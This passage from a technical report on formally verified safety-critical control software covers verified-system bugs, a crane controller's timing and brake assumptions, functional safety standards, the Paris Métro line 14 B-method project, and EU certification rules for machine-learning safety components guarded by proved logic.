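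| Proved protocols | 0 | |

For comparison, the researchers reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a deliberate search is good evidence that the proofs prevented them. The faulty interfaces typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of the trusted base.

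Recent projects have similar weak points. For example, some neural-network verifiers gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition, and people still had to review many lines for the AlphaProof Code proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its methods disables parts of a proved program and runs the verifier again. The IronFleet system still passed verification after they disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, so the specification did not require that code. An engineer could do the same with the crane by deleting the distance check. If the prover still accepts the controller, something is wrong with the specification, the assumptions or the tool.

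### One theorem from application to processor

Many of these bugs arose because code on one side of an interface relied on something the other side didn't provide. Erbsen argues in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* (2023) that separate proofs about neighbouring components cannot rule out such mismatches. The remedy is to prove both sides correct against the same description of the interface and then combine the proofs.

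Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues had already done this for a network-controlled lamp in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). They represented the application, drivers, compiler and processor in Rocq as one mathematical object and proved that the whole system works correctly.

The compiler and the processor, for example, are both verified against the same model of the RISC-V instruction set. One proof shows that any processor that follows the model runs the compiled program correctly. Another shows that this processor follows the model. Together they imply that this processor runs the program correctly, and the model no longer appears in the theorem. A mistake in the model, perhaps about how one instruction handles negative numbers, would therefore either make one of the proofs fail or do no harm in this device.

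Such a mistake could still matter if somebody later replaced the processor with a standard one. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) reports that the verified hardware worked with mainstream software and the verified software worked on mainstream hardware. This was a test rather than a proof, but it makes a serious mistake in the model less likely.

MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem as covering "everything digital". For a crane, the theorem would end at the electrical command to the brake. The trusted base would still include the tools that turn the processor's design into a chip, and the chip itself.

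A factory also has many kinds of sensors and drives, and each needs its own driver. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), no earlier effort had verified a driver for a realistic, non-trivial device, although Erbsen and colleagues call their own system realistic. Most earlier efforts required long manual proofs, which are hard to produce for every new device.

A proof about a driver also needs an accurate description of the device. Murphy, Rizaldi and colleagues (2025) derive one from the device's circuit design and prove that the two agree. Their example is a controller for I2C, a simple connection that many sensors use. For processors, Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports a proof that a small open-source processor from Microsoft executes instructions as the official RISC-V specification requires.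 That proof relies on a commercial tool, Cadence's Jasper, so Jasper becomes part of the trusted base.

### Deadlines and delays

A correct answer can still come too late. Kôika, a newer hardware framework from MIT CSAIL, supports reasoning about timing down to the single clock cycle. VeriPhy's approach is weaker. It measures time as it runs and treats a late control cycle as a departure from the model, so it detects lateness but doesn't rule it out.

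Burghardt ignored the switching times of his circuits. This is a reasonable simplification for electronic chips, but PLCs and brakes are much slower. If a signal changes just after a PLC has read its inputs, the PLC does not read the change until the next cycle, and it updates its outputs only at the end of that cycle. With a 10 ms cycle, the response can take nearly 20 ms, and the brake begins to move only after that.

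The table below compares several departures from the crane's model. In each case the crane is moving at 2 m/s, passes the check with no margin, accelerates for one control period and then brakes. The overrun is how far it would travel past the end stop if the stop were not there.

| Departure from the model | Overrun |
|---|---|
| Rounding in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic | about 0.001 mm |
| Rangefinder reading 5 mm too long | 5 mm |
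| Control period of 0.12 s instead of 0.1 s | 6 cm |
| Brake takes hold 0.2 s late | 41 cm |
| Worn brakes, 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | 53 cm |

Verified arithmetic removes the smallest error in this table, along with the danger of overflow. The two largest errors come from the brake, which lies outside every software proof. An engineer can allow for a known brake delay by adding the distance the crane covers during the delay to the limit. For a delay of 0.2 s, this raises the limit from 2.30 m to about 2.71 m.

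### Position errors in the forging cell

Burghardt also assumed that every machine and every blank is exactly where it should be, and he sketched how to do without this assumption. Each axiom about a handover gets a tolerance. For example, arm 1 safely picks up a blank if the blank lies within a distance ε₃ of the rotary table's centre. Each machine adds its own error to the position error of the blank it receives. The position error in the press is therefore the sum of the errors from the device that loads the feed belt, the belt itself, the table and the arm.

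Suppose these errors are at most 4, 3, 1 and 2 mm (invented figures). The blank may then be up to 10 mm out of place in the press. If the press can forge safely only when the blank is within 8 mm of its proper place, the proof fails even though every machine meets its own tolerance.

If a photocell stops each blank at the end of the belt to within 1 mm, the 7 mm of error from the loader and the belt no longer matters, and the total error falls to 4 mm. The photocell corrects errors only along the belt, so a guide rail would have to correct sideways errors. Errors in angle need particular care, because a longer arm turns the same angle into a larger displacement. If the robot turns half a degree too far, the end of a one-metre arm is almost 9 mm out of place.

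A proof that the press never forges a misplaced blank has to use the full 10 mm, because all four errors occasionally point the same way. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives √(16 + 9 + 1 + 4), or about 5.5 mm. That figure is within the press's tolerance and is a sensible estimate of how large the error usually is.

### Wear and sudden failure

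The envelope for weaker brakes, with its limit of 2.83 m, would prevent the half-metre overrun in the table. But someone still has to make sure that the braking deceleration never falls below 0.8 m/s².

A model-compliance check can catch gradual brake wear while the crane still has room to stop, because every ordinary stop also tests the brakes. The controller can measure the deceleration each time and take the crane out of service when the value falls below, say, 0.9 m/s². Checking the brakes only in an emergency would reveal the wear too late.

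Other failures happen without warning, such as a burst brake line, a stuck relay, or a bit flipped in the processor's memory by a stray particle. Engineers guard against these with redundancy, such as a second brake that can stop the crane alone. Two processors that run the same program and compare their outputs can detect a flipped bit but not a mistake in the program, because both would make it, so redundancy complements proof.

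Redundancy makes failures rarer but does not rule them out, so the guarantee for the real crane is probabilistic. If the theorem's assumptions A fail during a year with probability p, the crane meets the specification S for that year with probability at least 1 − p. A proof about the program cannot reduce p, which engineers have to estimate from tests and maintenance records.

Suppose the crane depends on a part that fails once in a million hours on average. The chance that the part fails during a year of continuous operation is about 0.9%. A company with 100 such cranes has a 58% chance of at least one failure in the year.

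A second brake greatly reduces the risk of failure, but less so if both brakes can fail for the same reason, as with the A320's struts and wheels. Suppose each brake fails in one emergency stop out of 1,000, and one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Both then fail in about 51 stops out of a million, instead of the one expected if they failed independently. Shared causes account for about 50 of those 51, so a third brake on the same supply would hardly reduce the risk.

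Failure rates do not apply to deliberate tampering, because an attacker can cause failures that rarely happen by chance. A Carnegie Mellon University team demonstrated one defence on a ground robot and a car by comparing the GPS position with the movement of the wheels. If the two disagree by more than the sensors' normal errors, someone may be faking the GPS signal. The team also detected replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds old sensor data to the controller. On a crane, comparing the rangefinder with the rotation of the motor would serve the same purpose, and it would also catch the faulty driver that keeps returning an old reading. It would not stop an attacker who falsifies both readings consistently or replaces the program on the controller.

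## What certification requires beyond a proof

Before a manufacturer can sell the crane, it must show that the crane is acceptably safe, and for some machines an independent body must agree. Much of the evidence follows standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. The parent standard is IEC 61508, but machine builders mostly use two related standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. Railways have their own, including EN 50128 for software.

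### From hazards to target failure rates

Certification starts with the machine's hazards. In the European Union, the legal basis will soon be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer has to consider how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards and estimate the risks. It must remove hazards by design where it can, add protective measures for the rest, and turn to warnings and training last. For the crane, the simplest measure may be a slower motor, because at 0.5 m/s the crane can stop within 12.5 cm instead of 2 m.

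If the customer needs 2 m/s, the manufacturer defines a safety function, a task that control equipment performs to reduce a particular risk. Here the function is to stop the crane before the end of the rail, using the rangefinder, the logic and the brake. Under ISO 13849, the function must meet a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The required level depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. If the crane could kill someone who had little chance of getting out of the way, but people seldom stand beyond the rail, the function needs level d.

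IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) instead:

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 level with the same hourly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

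"Low demand" means the plant needs the function at most once a year. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, and the company will accept an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in 500 cooling failures, a probability of 0.002, so it needs SIL 2.

### Where the proof counts

The crane needs its safety function much more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies. Suppose the rangefinder fails dangerously at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the logic hardware at 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake at 5 × 10⁻⁷ (invented figures). The total is 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is within SIL 2. The program does not appear in this sum, so proving it correct leaves the total unchanged. SIL 3 requires a total below 1 × 10⁻⁷. The rangefinder alone reaches that limit and the brake exceeds it, so the manufacturer would have to improve or duplicate both.

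These are random failures, which happen when hardware breaks. IEC 61508 treats systematic failures separately. They come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or maintenance instructions, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard has no failure-rate calculation for them and instead requires development and checking methods that become stricter at higher levels, competent staff, and an assessment by people independent of the project. The crane function has to meet the requirements for both kinds of failure, so reliable hardware cannot make up for careless programming.

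A synthesis proof is evidence against systematic failure. It shows that the program meets its specification for every input, and it is the best evidence available for that step. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) notes that EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods for software at SIL 3 and SIL 4. In these standards, that phrase means that developers who choose other methods must justify their choice.

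The proof also helps with related steps, such as maintenance, where staff can use its assumptions to decide what to measure, for instance whether braking deceleration stays at or above 1 m/s². But it cannot show that the hazard analysis found every danger, that the specification covers those dangers, or that an electrician connected the rangefinder to the right input. The manufacturer must check these through reviews, inspections and tests on the real crane.

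### Paris Métro line 14

The strongest precedent for certified software of this kind is the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presented it as a successful use of the B method in a large project. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that the developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada, a language common in safety-critical software.

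After the proofs, nobody found a bug in the safety-critical software during functional validation, integration, on-site testing or operation. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007.

B tools generate proof obligations, small theorems that together establish the program's correctness. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, reports that the developers of such software proved all of them. Engineers had to prove 3.3% to 8.1% of the obligations interactively (1,400 to 2,200 obligations). The higher figures appear to belong to line 14, which would give it about 27,000 obligations in total.

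The lower figures match those for the shuttle at Roissy airport, a later and larger project. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) reports 184,000 lines of B, 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,600 proof obligations for the shuttle. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* classifies the shuttle's software as SIL 4 and reports a higher count for the installed line, about 75,000 proofs for two programs.

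The proofs did not cover hardware faults. The Roissy code was written for Digisafe, a technique that attaches check codes to data so that processor errors can be detected while the program runs.

Line 14's impressive record, which comes from a company that sells B tools and services, can't by itself establish a SIL 4 failure rate. If a system runs for N hours without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Line 14 had been open for roughly 75,000 hours by 2007, which gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, too weak even for SIL 1. With 50 copies of the software running day and night, the bound would be 8 × 10⁻⁷. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸, as SIL 4 requires, would take 300 million hours without a failure. The case for the software therefore has to rest mainly on the proofs and the development process.

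### How refinement differs from synthesis

In the B method, an engineer starts with an abstract model of what the software should do and replaces it in stages with more concrete models. At each stage, the engineer proves that the new model does only what the previous one allowed.

For example, an abstract model might store the occupied sections of track as a set called *occupied*. When a train enters section i, the model adds i to the set. A program might instead keep a list of on/off flags, one per section, and set flag[i] to 1. The two versions are linked by the condition

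for every section j: j is in *occupied* exactly when flag[j] = 1.

The proof obligation is that if this condition holds before the train enters, it also holds afterwards. It does, because section i is now in the set and has its flag on, and nothing else has changed. If the engineer had written flag[i + 1] by mistake, the proof would fail.

In Manna and Waldinger's method, the proof would produce the flag as a term that unification substitutes for an unknown, whereas in B the engineer has to think of the flag and then prove that it works. Refinement is therefore closer to verification in small steps, which is also how Burghardt described much of his own work. It suits large programs because every stage produces many small proof obligations, most of which a prover can settle automatically. At Roissy, the prover settled 89% of them at its lowest setting.

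The difference has narrowed in practice. At Roissy, a tool that applied refinement rules wrote 118,000 lines (64%) of the B model, and engineers could add rules. The tool chose the concrete program, much as a synthesis tool would.

Both methods end with a theorem that holds only if its assumptions are true. Siemens had also used B to develop and prove the control software for the San Juan metro. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues explain in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that those proofs assumed certain properties of the track layout, which somebody had to check separately. Certifying the software alone would not have shown that the track had these properties. The usual B prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so the team used another tool, ProB.

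### Standards for learned components

There is no comparable precedent for a neural network in a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, is a technical report. It describes risks and methods but contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It distinguishes three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects hands near a press
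- equipment that AI controls and a conventional safety function protects
- AI that helps people design a safety function, such as a language model that writes PLC code

The successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. The first contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC registered it in May 2024. The second gives guidance, and its scope again includes conventional safety functions around an AI system. The third contains examples. It was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

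Until the requirements part is available, a manufacturer that puts a network inside a safety function must agree with its assessor on much of the evidence case by case. Testing alone is unlikely to be enough. By the rule used for line 14, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the least strict target within SIL 2, takes three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years for one crane. Simulation can supply those hours much faster, but the simulator then becomes part of the evidence.

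### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) states. (The version first published has 14 January, which some news reports still repeat, but the European Union issued a correction in July 2023.)

The Regulation requires a third party to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises. When a manufacturer builds such systems into a machine, a third party must assess those systems but not the rest of the machine. The stated reasons include the systems' opacity and dependence on data. Software that cannot learn or evolve is exempt from this rule.

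It is unclear how this applies to a network that is frozen after training. Such a network may be exempt because it cannot learn while the machine runs, but it is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. A cautious manufacturer would plan for a third-party assessment.

A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space", and a proved control envelope is a direct way to show this for the quantities it covers. The machine must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

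The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of rules for the same components. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. As the law firm Cooley explains, the amendments resolve the overlap by removing machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
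|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses that it lists itself, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the equivalent requirements on machinery |

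For up to 18 months, a third party will have to assess learned safety components without the detailed AI requirements, which are due later.

The amendments also clarify which AI systems count as safety components under the Act. A system used solely to optimise performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that drives the crane efficiently may or may not count. If a guard stops every dangerous command, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the network endangers nobody. An authority might disagree, because the definition doesn't mention guards, but without a guard the argument would fail.

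### Why the guard is easier to certify

A proved guard around the crane's network is a short program with fixed logic, and existing standards cover such programs. Its specification is a formula about distance and speed, which an assessor can compare with the hazard analysis. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can themselves assess a conventional logic unit for safety functions if they follow suitable harmonised standards.

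With the guard in place, the safety function consists of the rangefinder, the guard and the brake. The network is outside it, so nobody has to estimate the network's failure rate or define what a correct camera image looks like. This no longer holds if the guard relies on the network's distance estimate.

The manufacturer also has to show that the network cannot interfere with the guard. If both run on one computer, the network might overwrite the guard's memory or use up its processing time. IEC 61508 requires developers to treat all the software on such a computer as safety-related unless they show that its parts are sufficiently independent. Running the network and the guard on separate hardware is often the simplest solution.

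The network's quality still matters somewhat. If the network requests a dangerous acceleration once a year, an inspection may reveal a fault in the guard before the fault does any harm, but at ten such requests an hour, the same fault is likely to cause a collision within minutes.

### Retraining and changes to the plant

Evidence about the old network doesn't automatically carry over to a retrained one. If the network is inside the safety function, the manufacturer has to identify which tests and proofs the change affects and repeat them. The 340 years of failure-free operation would also have to start over.

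The legal test is narrower. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already in use is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. Suppose a factory retrains the crane's network on its own data, and the crane now approaches the end stop faster, so the factory has to add a protective device and alter the safety controls. If the manufacturer did not foresee the change, the factory must carry out the new assessment.

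A manufacturer can plan for retraining by including it in the original risk assessment, but a network that doesn't exist yet is hard to assess. A guard makes this much easier because its theorem holds for any network, so the manufacturer can assess all future versions at once. The manufacturer should still check that a new version doesn't slow the guard down or trigger it much more often.

Changes to the plant, by contrast, leave the guard's code untouched but can make its assumptions false. If a new brake decelerates the crane at 0.9 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², a crane moving at 2 m/s needs 2.54 m ahead of it before it may accelerate, up from 2.30 m. A guard with the old limit is then no longer safe.

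The formula behind the limit holds for any braking rate, so nobody has to prove it again. An engineer only has to measure the new brake, enter the value and test the result. The metro builders similarly separate program and plant. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports that Alstom and Siemens reuse as much of their existing B models as possible for new lines, and the San Juan example shows what remains to be checked at each site. But a change that introduces a new quantity, such as a load hanging from a long rope, requires a new model and a new proof.

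### How much credit a proof should earn

Manufacturers have little reason to pay for a proof if they must still run every test it makes redundant. Ter Beek and colleagues argue that evidence from testing "can never be strong enough on its own", although they regard proof as a complement to testing, not a replacement. Testing Line 14's 86,000 lines of proved code found no errors, which supports giving proofs more credit. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the industry's software standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they can justify it.

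An assessor can reply that many of the tests a manufacturer would like to drop also check the theorem's assumptions, for example by revealing a slow brake or a swapped wire. This is a good reason to keep tests of the whole machine, but a weaker one to keep tests of a single proved function, which mostly repeat what the proof established.

IEC 61508 also sets requirements for tools, and these are stricter for a tool that can introduce errors into the program, such as a compiler, than for one that can only fail to detect them. A synthesis tool falls in the stricter class because it writes the program. If it also outputs its proof, a separate checker can verify the result, and the assessor can concentrate on the checker. This greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, found a build tool that reported incorrect programs as verified.

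The objection about competence is harder to answer. In a survey of 130 formal methods experts that ter Beek and colleagues cite, 71.5% named engineers' lack of training as an obstacle to wider use, and 66.9% said that academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance. Most respondents (58.5%) thought that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, but they have built careers on these methods and may be biased. Assessors need training too, because someone who cannot read the specification cannot tell a strong theorem from a vacuous one.

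A reasonable rule would let a proof replace tests of only the property it proves, and only if an independent checker accepts the proof and a competent person has reviewed the specification and the assumptions.
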